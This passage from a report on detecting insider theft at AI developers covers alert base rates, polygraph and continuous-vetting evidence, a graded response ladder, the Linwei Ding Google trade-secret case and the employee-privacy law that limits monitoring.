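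A rule about copying can do much better. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of disloyal staff and wrongly flags 2 per cent of loyal staff. Among 2,000 staff, two of them disloyal, it would produce an average of 1.6 true alerts and about 40 false ones. About 4 per cent of the people flagged would be disloyal, which is roughly forty times the base rate, but the rule would still flag about 25 loyal people for each disloyal one.

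The team could require a second sign that half of disloyal staff and 5 per cent of loyal staff show. If the two signs are independent, only 2 of the 40 loyal people flagged by the first sign would remain, along with an expected 0.8 disloyal people. About 29 per cent of those still flagged would be disloyal.

| Rule | Disloyal staff flagged, of 2 | Loyal staff flagged, of 1,998 | Share of flagged people who are disloyal |
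|---|---|---|---|
| Any trip abroad | 1.2 | 599 | 0.2% |
| Unusual copying | 1.6 | 40 | 4% |
| Copying and an independent second sign | 0.8 | 2 | 29% |
| Copying and a second sign that 40% of the loyal copiers share | 0.8 | 16 | 5% |

The 0.8 is an average. Each of the two disloyal employees has a 40 per cent chance of showing both signs, so the company has a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of them and a 36 per cent chance of missing them both. The stricter rule spares 38 innocent people but catches half as many disloyal staff on average.

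The team doesn't have to choose between those outcomes if it uses the second sign to decide whom to check first, starting with the three or so people who show both signs. The remaining 39 include, on average, another 0.8 disloyal employees, or about 1 in 48. They deserve a quick check of where the copied files went, but not an interrogation.

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Among 2,000 loyal staff, a rule that wrongly flags 2 per cent each year produces 40 false alerts a year, while one that wrongly flags 2 per cent each quarter produces 160. A rule that wrongly flags one in a thousand each day would produce about 500 over 250 working days. If those alerts fell at random, 22 per cent of loyal staff would be flagged at least once during the year.

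### When two signs have the same cause

The jump from 4 to 29 per cent depends on the two signs being independent among loyal staff. Suppose the second sign is working late at night. An engineer preparing a model release may copy huge files and work until two in the morning for the same reason. If 40 per cent of the loyal staff who copy huge files also work late, 16 of them remain after the second check instead of 2. Only about 5 per cent of the people left are then disloyal, hardly more than the 4 per cent with the copying rule alone, and the second check still misses half the disloyal people the first one caught.

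Travel can be even more misleading. People often download papers, slides and data before a trip, so loyal staff who copy files are more likely than other loyal staff to be about to travel. Suppose 28 of the 40 innocent copiers (70 per cent) have a trip coming up, compared with 60 per cent of the guilty ones. Requiring a trip as well as copying would then lower the share of guilty people among those flagged from 4 per cent to just over 3 per cent. In this example, a trip is weak evidence of innocence, because it explains the copying.

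A team can use its own data to check whether two warning signs tend to occur together in innocent staff. It should count how many of the people whom the copying rule flagged, but who were later cleared, also showed the second sign, rather than use the rate for the whole staff. It should also prefer signs from different sources. Two alerts from one access log may both come from a single mislabelled account, but a file copy and a payment from a competitor are unlikely to result from the same clerical error.

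Warning signs can tend to appear together among disloyal staff too. Careless thieves may set off every rule, so adding rules may catch the same people repeatedly and still miss careful thieves who set off none.

### Fixed rules and statistical scores

A fixed rule raises an alert under a stated condition, such as when an account copies more than 100 gigabytes of restricted material in a day. Staff can understand the rule, an auditor can test it, and the team can tell an employee exactly why it called her. But an employee who learns the limit can copy 90 gigabytes a day and have more than a terabyte after twelve days. The team therefore needs a second limit on the monthly total, and has to revise both limits as people's work changes.

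A statistical score adds up the evidence instead. Suppose each point doubles the odds that a person is disloyal. Someone who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal needs about ten points to be as likely disloyal as loyal. Under the assumed figures above, a trip is worth 1 point, unusual copying 5.3, and the second sign 3.3. Someone with all three has 9.6 points, or a 44 per cent chance of being disloyal, if the signs are independent. Someone who doesn't show the second sign loses almost a point. A score can therefore use weak evidence that would be useless as a rule by itself.

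But the points are hard to get right. A company can measure how often loyal staff copy large files, since nearly all its staff are loyal, but it has no such data on disloyal staff if it has never caught one. Even if it knew of ten past thieves and the rule would have caught eight, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Many systems avoid this problem by scoring how unusual someone's behaviour is, but that can give a high score to an engineer who has just changed teams.

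Fixed rules are a better basis than scores for alerts that can affect someone's access, but scores help analysts decide which alerts to read first. US background checks already use software in a similar supporting role. A DCSA official described using AI "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An analyst who sees a score should also see the entries behind it, because the score alone doesn't show whether two signs have the same cause.

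### Lessons from the polygraph

The best-known official calculation of this kind is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the scientific evidence on using lie detectors to screen staff, including those at the US Energy Department's laboratories. The calculation assumes 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test somewhat more accurate than the evidence supported.

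| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the sensitive setting, only about 1 in 200 of the staff who fail is a spy. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of staff correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge such a system. A program that labelled everyone at the invented developer loyal would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but catch no spies.

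The assumed accuracy of the copying rule is generous compared with the polygraph example. Both catch 80 per cent of wrongdoers, but the sensitive polygraph flags 16 per cent of loyal people and the copying rule only 2 per cent. At the polygraph's rates, the developer would get 320 false alerts instead of 40. A company should measure its rule's false alarm rate on several months of its own logs before the rule affects anyone.

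The council found little evidence that laboratory results would carry over to real screening. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy involved questions about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them also simulated screening. Participants had much less to lose than a real spy or a wrongly accused employee. The council thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field, and warned that trained spies might learn to beat the test.

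It recommended that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed follow-up and never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests because they can check positive results with a more accurate one, but the polygraph had no such second test. File copying is easier to follow up because, if the log shows where the copies went, the team can inspect that machine and perhaps settle the matter without asking anyone about their loyalty.

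The council did see some value in the test for deterring people and getting them to confess. Both effects depend on people believing in the test, and that belief can also lead managers to relax other precautions. Similarly, a developer that trusts the alerts from its joined records too much might drop two-person authorisation, which still works against a thief who never triggers an alert.

### Testing detectors on invented employees

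Research on software that detects insider threats has a similar problem with realism. Companies rarely publish their employees' logs, and few have enough confirmed thefts to study. Many researchers therefore test their software on the CERT dataset, a synthetic record of logins, emails, web visits and file copying that Carnegie Mellon University produced for this purpose.

In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 invented employees are malicious. If the assumed copying rule performed equally well there, it would produce 56 true alerts and about 19 false ones, so 75 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. At the developer, the figure is 4 per cent because a much smaller share of the staff are malicious. A published result of 75 per cent could therefore be accurate and still be of little use to a security manager in judging the alerts she would receive.

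A later version has 5 malicious employees among 4,000, which is closer to a plausible base rate. But with only five cases, catching one more raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The malicious employees also follow scripts. In one, an employee starts working after hours, uses a removable drive for the first time, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. Software may become very good at recognising that sequence and still be unable to recognise a researcher who photographs her screen.

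The CERT data also contain no travel reports or building-entry records, so a good score on that data can't show that combining those records helps. A developer could test the combined records by having a few staff, with permission, carry out harmless mock thefts. This would show whether the alert reached an analyst in time, but not how a real thief behaves.

### What continuous vetting has produced

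The US government runs a much larger alert system called continuous vetting. It enrols people in positions of trust in automated record checks and sends an alert when something needs review. It replaced the practice of reinvestigating these people every few years. Continuous vetting doesn't compare trips with file access, so its results are better evidence about how to handle alerts than about whether the rules in this section would work.

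Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled. That figure comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last three months of 2025, published by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials overseeing the reform. At the same rate, 2,000 staff would produce about 23 alerts a quarter, or 90 a year. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones's guide for clearance holders, points out that an actionable alert means only that new information needs review, and is neither a finding nor a suspension.

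The number of alerts has changed too quickly to be a measure of disloyalty. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony for the congressional auditor GAO, Czyz (2026) reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Jones measured the bars on an official chart and estimated that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 the following quarter, then fell to about 50,000. The number of problem employees is very unlikely to have fallen by more than half in three months. Changes in who was enrolled, what the system checked or how officials counted alerts are more plausible explanations, though the council hasn't given one.

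DCSA, which runs the main vetting service, estimates that it now learns of problem behaviour three years earlier for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. That would be a large benefit, since someone with growing debts is easier to help early. But the agency is assessing its own programme, and GAO found more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed unreliable, although those data covered matters such as processing times, not alerts.

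The council's progress reports give the number of alerts and enrolments, but not the number of suspensions or revoked clearances that followed, so they can't show what share of alerts concerned a dangerous person. The 4 per cent and 29 per cent above are meant to estimate that share. Contractors want better figures too. ClearanceJobs reports that industry representatives pressed DCSA on what kinds of alerts it receives and how long they take to resolve.

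*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled over 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department rated 92 per cent of them low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. Its total is so much larger than the council's that it probably includes alerts the council wouldn't count as actionable. Even so, the department rated about 10,000 alerts high risk in three months.

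The programme has struggled with follow-up. In the spring of 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for investigators to resolve an issue rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Jamison reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts have kept employees from moving into new jobs, and DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people involved. An alert can therefore harm an innocent person's career without anyone deciding that she did something wrong.

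Scale explains part of this. DCSA's vetting services support more than four million federal personnel, according to the *Overbaugh Written Statement* to Congress (Overbaugh, 2026). By mid-2026 the government had enrolled 78 per cent of its vetted workforce in continuous vetting, but the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that quarter rated progress on managing risk "Poor", citing delays in improving the system. An AI developer has far fewer people to cover. It can avoid the same backlog by working out how many alerts its analysts can resolve in a week and setting its rules to produce no more than that.

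### The ladder of responses

When an alert is still unresolved after the routine checks, the team can ask the person about it, narrow or suspend their access, open an investigation, or refer the case to the authorities. Each step does more harm to an innocent person than the one before, so it needs better evidence.

| Step | Evidence it should require | Harm if she is innocent | Risk if she is guilty |
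|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | One alert that routine checks can't explain | Brief embarrassment, worse if it keeps happening | She learns that the team has noticed and can destroy evidence |
| Narrow access | A doubtful answer, or no answer, about material that would be costly to lose | Some of her work stops | She can still misuse the access she keeps |
| Suspend sensitive access | Two independent signs, or proof that someone else controls her account | Her projects stall and colleagues start to wonder | She still has anything she has already copied |
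| Investigate | A specific suspected act, with records to support it | Weeks of intrusion and lasting distrust | A slow inquiry gives her time to leave |
| Refer to the authorities | Evidence of a crime, or an immediate danger | An inquiry that the company can't call off | Her know-how may already have reached a buyer |

Before asking the employee anything, the team should save the relevant logs so that nobody can delete them. They should then speak to her as someone who is probably innocent: "Your account copied 200 gigabytes on Tuesday. Can you tell us what that was for?" She may say she was moving test data for her conference talk, which the team can check in the logs.

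Questioning a flagged person is also a test, with its own error rates. Suppose the question and the check that follows clear 90 per cent of innocent people and a quarter of guilty ones. The copying rule flagged 40 innocent and 1.6 guilty people, so 4 innocent and 1.2 guilty people would remain. The guilty share would rise from 4 to 23 per cent, and 36 innocent people would return to work after a short conversation. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests in this way, but found no serious studies of doing so for security screening.

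Sometimes the conversation reveals a problem the company can help with, such as debt or pressure from someone abroad. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends working directly with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. Staff are more likely to admit such problems if they expect help rather than automatic suspension.

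The team shouldn't wait until it is nearly certain of theft before restricting access. If losing the weights would cost the developer $100 million, a 4 per cent chance that an employee is stealing them is an expected loss of up to $4 million. Suspending her permission to copy them for two days might cost a few thousand dollars in lost work. The same calculation doesn't justify dismissing her, because dismissal adds little protection once she can't copy the weights. If the developer dismissed everyone at that level of suspicion, it would dismiss 24 innocent people for every guilty one.

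Evidence that an account is out of its owner's control justifies suspending the account at once, but not treating the owner as a suspect. In the badge case, the team would disable the badge, save the door footage and check which computers someone used in that room. Meanwhile, the researcher could continue her family visit without losing her job or reputation.

An employee who is herself under suspicion should lose sensitive access before a difficult meeting. MacGlashing describes how an engineer at Opexus, a government contractor, used his still-active access to delete dozens of federal databases minutes into the meeting where the company was firing him. A suspension also needs an end date. Suspending all 40 innocent copiers for 13 days, the time Homeland Security takes to review an average alert, would lose the developer about 360 working days, or a year and a half of one person's work.

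A named person should approve each suspension and record the reasons. ODNI's standards allow software and contractors to help prepare a case, but only a federal employee can approve a decision to suspend or revoke a clearance. The standards also require agencies to assess only credible adverse information or well-founded allegations. A developer could adopt both rules, with someone outside the analyst's team making the decision. A high score alone would not satisfy the second rule, because it may only mean that the researcher had an unusual week.

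An investigation starts from a particular act, such as an employee copying a training method to a private account on Tuesday. It should examine only the records that bear on that act, within limits set by a lawyer, and not search the rest of the employee's life for other wrongdoing. If it finds good evidence of a crime, the company can refer the case to law enforcement. When the danger is immediate, the company shouldn't escalate one step at a time. ODNI requires agencies to promptly refer signs of an immediate threat of violence, espionage or destruction of property to the proper security or law enforcement authorities.

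If the researcher's explanation holds up, the team should restore her access the same day and tell anyone who knew about the suspension that she did nothing wrong. The team should also mark the alert as explained so that it adds nothing to her score next time. Otherwise, a loyal employee who often travels and moves large files for work would collect enough cleared alerts to look like a spy.

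## What the records caught and missed in known cases

On three days in December 2023, somebody used Linwei Ding's badge at a Google office in California while he was in China. Ding, a Google software engineer, had already moved more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI systems to a private account. Google had the badge records, a log of his uploads and the network address of his laptop, but it learned what he was doing from an outsider.

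In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. The Justice Department is appealing that decision, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

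### What Ding could reach

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to the designs of Google's own AI chips and to the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He took written research know-how, not model weights.

Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how many other people had the same access. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose jobs required them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers told the jury that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in dispute. The guilty verdicts don't settle how many people had access. If the defence was right, an access register would have given a security team almost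 no reason to look at Ding in particular.

Export law wouldn't have singled Ding out either. He is a Chinese national, but he became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, so he was no longer a foreign person under the deemed-export rule when he started copying in 2022.

### A year of uploads

The indictment dates the main uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reports that Ding moved 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 documents within about three months, including 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets.

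When he flew to China on 29 October 2022, more than half of the alleged secrets had already left Google's network. A travel report filed the day before his flight could not have protected them, but it could have prompted somebody to check his upload log, which by then showed hundreds of transfers to a private account. That check might have prevented the loss of the other 50 documents.

Ding stayed in China for 147 days and met investors on behalf of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that had offered to make him chief technology officer. Google told staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for people travelling to China. Prosecutors don't say in either indictment whether Google knew about this stay.

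Google's monitoring had two difficulties, according to testimony described by The Wire China. The first was the volume of data, since one system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on staff activity and another tracked six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's roughly 1,200 documents counted as one upload, they made up about one in every 1.8 million uploads and downloads over the year. The second was that the way Ding copied the documents removed identifying details that the monitoring software relied on. A rule based on the destination and number of files would have depended less on those details.

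### How Google found out

| Date | What happened | Record that existed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Ding uploads nearly 600 documents | Upload log | None until December 2023 |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China for 147 days | Login addresses, and a travel report if he made one | None known |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads 66 more files, this time from China | Upload log | Google notices and questions him six days later |
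| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans his badge in California | Badge log, camera footage and login addresses | Google checks the footage on about 29 December |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Airline booking | The FBI finds it in early January |
| 28 December 2023 | An outsider tells Google about his investor presentation in Beijing | None at Google | Google suspends his access and searches his past activity |

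The alert on the 66 files worked. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that Ding was about to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 am Pacific time, which was 1 am in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he thought Ding wasn't in the office.

That same day, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office. Google had an automatic alert, which the indictment calls an "Impossible Location Signal", for conflicts between an employee's badge scans and network logins. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch, and it is unclear whether the alert never fired or nobody acted on it.

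The colleague, an intern, testified that it wasn't unusual for Google staff to scan badges for one another after the company began enforcing office attendance in 2023. If so, the attendance policy had made the badge log less reliable as a security record. Staff had an everyday reason to falsify it, and an analyst who saw a badge in the wrong place could reasonably suspect that a colleague was doing someone a favour. A developer that wants to know where its staff are should probably not use its badge log to check attendance.

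Fuller asked Ding whether he planned to leave, and Ding said no. Ding then signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case. The earlier uploads were already in Google's records, but Google found them only when it searched his history three weeks later.

The US Department of Justice says in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, its statement on the verdict, that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he made the download after Google had closed its inquiry. If Fuller's team had looked back over a year of Ding's uploads when it found the 66 files, it could have cut off his access before the download.

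It isn't known who tipped off Google on 28 December. The company suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, but his laptop still worked the next morning, and he deleted thousands of exported files before Google locked it. This didn't help him much, because Google had its own logs and the FBI later used a warrant to obtain the contents of his private accounts.

Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents discovered that Ding was due to fly in two days, and on 6 January they searched his home and took his passport. The travel record that mattered most was therefore an airline booking that Google didn't know about. Even a strict company rule on reporting travel might not have revealed it, since Ding was hiding his plans.

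The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. The trial evidence supports this for the 66 files, but not for the much larger set the engineer had taken earlier. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". He had the benefit of hindsight, but Google had the data and an alert designed to detect this kind of theft.

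### A claim about a move to a rival

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a different kind of accusation in August 2025, when it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California. The company alleged that Li copied confidential material to storage he controlled shortly before leaving to join OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a civil suit, not findings.

Both companies had offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, so an engineer could move from one to the other without flying. A travel report would therefore not have helped, even if every claim were true. The relevant records for such a claim are the access log and the date the employee gave notice.

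Ding's case shows how far back a company may need to look when it reviews a departing employee's activity. He finished his main uploads almost eight months before he resigned. A review of his last 90 days would have found the 66 files from December and missed more than a thousand others. Google could reconstruct the theft because it still had records from 19 months earlier. If it had deleted upload records after a year, it would have lost the records of the first seven months, including the period when he took more than half of the alleged secrets.

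### What travel and access records can't cover

Recruiters don't need to meet their targets abroad. A recruiter in China began exchanging messages with Ding in August 2020, and from 2021 to early 2022 put him in touch with six Chinese companies. In spring 2022 the recruiter arranged a video call with Rongshu's chairman. All this happened more than five months before Ding's flight, so a debriefing after the trip would have come over two years after the first messages. A rule on reporting foreign contacts would have applied to those messages, but his employer would have learned of them through the rule only if Ding had reported them.

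The clearest example in Ding's case of material reaching an outsider did not require anyone to carry it abroad. In August 2023, while applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, Ding uploaded a demonstration video from his work computer to a private account and made it available to anyone with the link. A MiraclePlus executive watched it three days later, according to activity logs that The Wire China describes. Prosecutors alleged that the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

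The evidence about know-how is weaker. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his engineers about Google's internal library and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, "but knowledge is not" covered once someone leaves the job. He also suggested waiting to talk about it until he got back. The exchange shows that a buyer wanted what Ding knew, and it gives some support to watching travel, because Ding preferred to talk in person. But it doesn't show what he later told anyone. The claim that know-how leaves no log therefore rests mainly on reasoning, although it is hard to dispute.

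Expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the documents would be without Ding. The government's experts said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate all or part of the system from the 105 documents. Both could be partly right if the documents were much more useful to an engineer who already knew the system. In that case, a company that recovers the files but loses the engineer has still lost the engineer's knowledge of the system.

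For the same reason, a job change may transfer more know-how than a trip. A researcher at a conference dinner can answer questions for three hours, but a new employee can answer them every working day and notice what her colleagues have failed to ask. Ding was preparing to move permanently to China, where he could have given his company that kind of help. However, neither his case nor xAI's allegations measure how much know-how moves with a person, so this comparison is based on reasoning rather than data.

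Google couldn't rely on what Ding reported about himself. He never told the company about Rongshu or about Zhisuan, the company he founded in 2023. When Fuller asked whether he had another job, he denied it, and his signed statement didn't mention the files he had taken earlier. One person's lies don't establish how often staff lie on travel reports, but they show why a company should check a reassuring answer against its logs before it closes a case.

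Travel records also can't help a company detect threats from software agents or outside hackers. Neither case tests this point, but it needs little evidence, because agents don't travel and a hacker on another continent who steals a password doesn't appear in staff travel records. Distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its answers, can be done without an insider, so better travel reporting by a developer's staff would not stop it. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale.

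Publicly known cases are also a biased sample, so they can show how records fail but not how often. Eftimiades thought Ding had advertised what he was doing more blatantly than people in other cases he had seen, for example by telling investors he could rebuild Google's platform. A thief who kept quiet might never have prompted a tip. But the sample also leaves out successes, because a company that stops a theft early may have no reason to announce it.

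### Do records deter people?

Defenders of these records often argue that people behave better when they expect a company to check, even if nobody reads the records. Some evidence suggests that the records affected Ding. He arranged the badge scans because he knew the records would otherwise show his absence. When a colleague praised their pitch to investors, he replied that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for some time.

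Fear of discovery led Ding to conceal the trip, but it didn't stop him from taking the files. His case can't show whether records deter other people, because an engineer who considered copying files and decided against it would leave no trace. A company could test for deterrence by telling some teams about a new monitoring rule before others and comparing their uploads.

Prosecutors asked for Ding to serve 70 months in prison, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. On 1 September 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria imposed 12 months less a day. He went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it didn't reflect how serious the theft was. An engineer considering a similar theft might notice the short sentence, or that Ding lost his career and his liberty over files that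 prosecutors never showed he had passed on.

The US government has since tried to deter the companies that might benefit. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms under a law against stealing American trade secrets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. It is too early to know whether the sanctions will make other investors more careful about where a founder's technology came from.

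### Records as evidence

The case for records is much stronger once a company has a suspect. Within about a week of the tip, Google had searched Ding's history, recovered his devices and gone to the FBI. At trial, prosecutors matched the dates of his uploads to his business activities and argued that he took more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in about three hours. In June 2026 Chhabria wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

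The logs were less useful for showing whether Ding was working for a state. Judge Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Much of the evidence about the government came from later. Ding circulated a presentation citing Chinese national policy in November 2023 and applied to a state talent programme that December, months after the main uploads. His travels didn't provide that proof either. The judge found no sign at trial that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

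A record of someone's movements can show that he was in Beijing without showing whom he worked for. This matters for any policy that treats a trip to China as a sign of working for the Chinese state, especially after the mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin that The Wire China describes. If the appeal court restores the espionage convictions, the case would be stronger evidence of a threat from the state, but the badge and upload records would not change.

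### Working out what is gone

After a theft, a company needs to know what it has lost so that it can decide which projects to change and whom to warn. In Ding's case, the number of files known or alleged to have been taken kept rising. Google knew of 66 when it closed its first inquiry. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed that March, alleged that he had uploaded more than 500. By February 2025 prosecutors alleged more than 1,000, and at trial the total passed 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Part of the increase may reflect different ways of counting, but a company that had planned its response around the first figure would have badly underestimated the loss.

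The records could also help set an upper limit on the estimated damage. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he opened his notes after uploading them to his private account. His lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the material. Investigators had the devices and the account contents, so they had a reasonable chance of finding any electronic transfer. That doesn't prove he shared nothing, but it gave Google more reason to think the files had gone no further than it would have had from knowing only that an engineer had left for Beijing.

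The same method can't show the limits of what Ding said aloud. He spent 147 days in China on his first long stay and returned in 2023 to meet investors and prospective customers. Google can list the pages he copied before and after those meetings, but it would have to ask him or others who were there to learn what he explained.

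## Privacy, discrimination and the freedom to leave

Google could reconstruct what Linwei Ding took because it logged the uploads of all its employees, almost all of whom were honest. Suppose this report's hypothetical developer responds to his case by requiring all 5,000 of its staff to report every private trip abroad. An engineer would have to tell the security team about a visit to a fertility clinic in Spain, and a receptionist with no sensitive access would have to report a week in Portugal.

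### Testing a rule on private holidays

Privacy laws differ in their wording, but a programme with good answers to seven questions will meet much of what most of them require. The order of the questions matters because a company can't decide how much data to collect or how long to keep them until it can say what they are for.

| Question | A workable answer for private holidays |
|---|---|
| Purpose: what will the company do with the report? | Suspend the traveller's sensitive access and offer a briefing |
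| Necessity: would that fail without the report? | Only for people who have sensitive access |
| Least intrusive means: could it ask for less? | Dates, and the country if a briefing depends on it |
| Notice: do staff know beforehand? | A written explanation before anyone accepts the post |
| Retention: when does the company delete the report? | Three months after the traveller returns, unless an inquiry is open |
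| Who may see it? | A few named security officers, and not the traveller's manager |
| Appeal: who can correct a mistake? | Someone outside the security team, within a fixed time |

The rule for all staff is broader than necessary. If everyone makes two foreign trips a year, the developer will collect 10,000 reports, 6,000 of them from people who have no sensitive access to suspend. Limiting the rule to the 300 most sensitive posts cuts the total to 600. Covering everyone in the same kind of post also avoids singling anyone out, a fair concern that a security chief might raise in defence of a universal rule.

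The company could ask even the 30 weight custodians for less than a full itinerary. A custodian could enter only her travel dates in the access system, which would switch off her account until she returned. But the company could not then brief her about the country she was visiting, so it has a reason to ask for her destination. It has much less reason to ask for her companions' names, which the US government requires from clearance holders.

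### Data protection and works councils in Europe

A developer with an office in Paris or Munich has to follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Staff consent rarely works as the legal basis for collecting travel reports, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer who pays their salary. The company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it has a real interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the employee's interests don't outweigh its own.

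Holidays also reveal facts that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this stricter protection covers data that could reveal such facts indirectly. A trip to Mecca during the hajj or to a cancer clinic would probably qualify. Legitimate interests alone don't justify handling such data, so a company that collects full itineraries may need a further legal ground that it doesn't have. Collecting only dates largely avoids the problem.

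The GDPR also requires a written assessment before an employer starts high-risk monitoring, and gives staff a right to a copy of their data, with some exceptions. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council also needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so software that joins badge, travel and access records clearly falls within the rule. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A developer with a works council in Munich therefore can't extend its San Francisco system there at short notice, but it can settle with the council in advance which alerts an analyst may open and for what reasons.

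The leading European case on reading employees' messages is Bărbulescu v Romania. In July 2007 a Romanian company recorded nine days of an engineer's chat messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée and his brother, then dismissed him for using its equipment privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. He knew the company banned private use, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it had warned him that it might monitor and read his messages.

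The court told national judges to examine whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards he had. For an AI developer, the log of staff prompts to internal models is likely to be the hardest monitoring to justify under these tests. Reading what an employee typed is more intrusive than counting how much an account copies, so the company needs a stronger reason to do it.

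### California's privacy and background-check laws

Since January 2023, California's consumer privacy law has given employees of larger businesses many of the rights that customers have. The employer must say what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, but the law has an exception for data needed for security, so an employee who steals files before leaving can't require the company to erase the record of the uploads. The law treats immigration status, ethnic origin and precise location as sensitive data.

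California's constitution adds a right to privacy that people can enforce against private companies. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the reasons for it. California has no equivalent of the German works council's veto, so a developer can start monitoring without anyone's approval, and a court may rule years later that it went too far.

Security specialists complain most about the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which governs background reports on people's character, reputation and way of living. An employer that buys such a report on a job candidate must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that these requirements in effect prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence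 assessment to its subject. Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage, wants Congress to override the state law.

His objection is strongest when a developer hires a private intelligence firm to look into someone before giving her access to the weights. If the firm finds that her former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service, and she is an agent herself, a copy of the report would show her what the company knows and perhaps how it found out.

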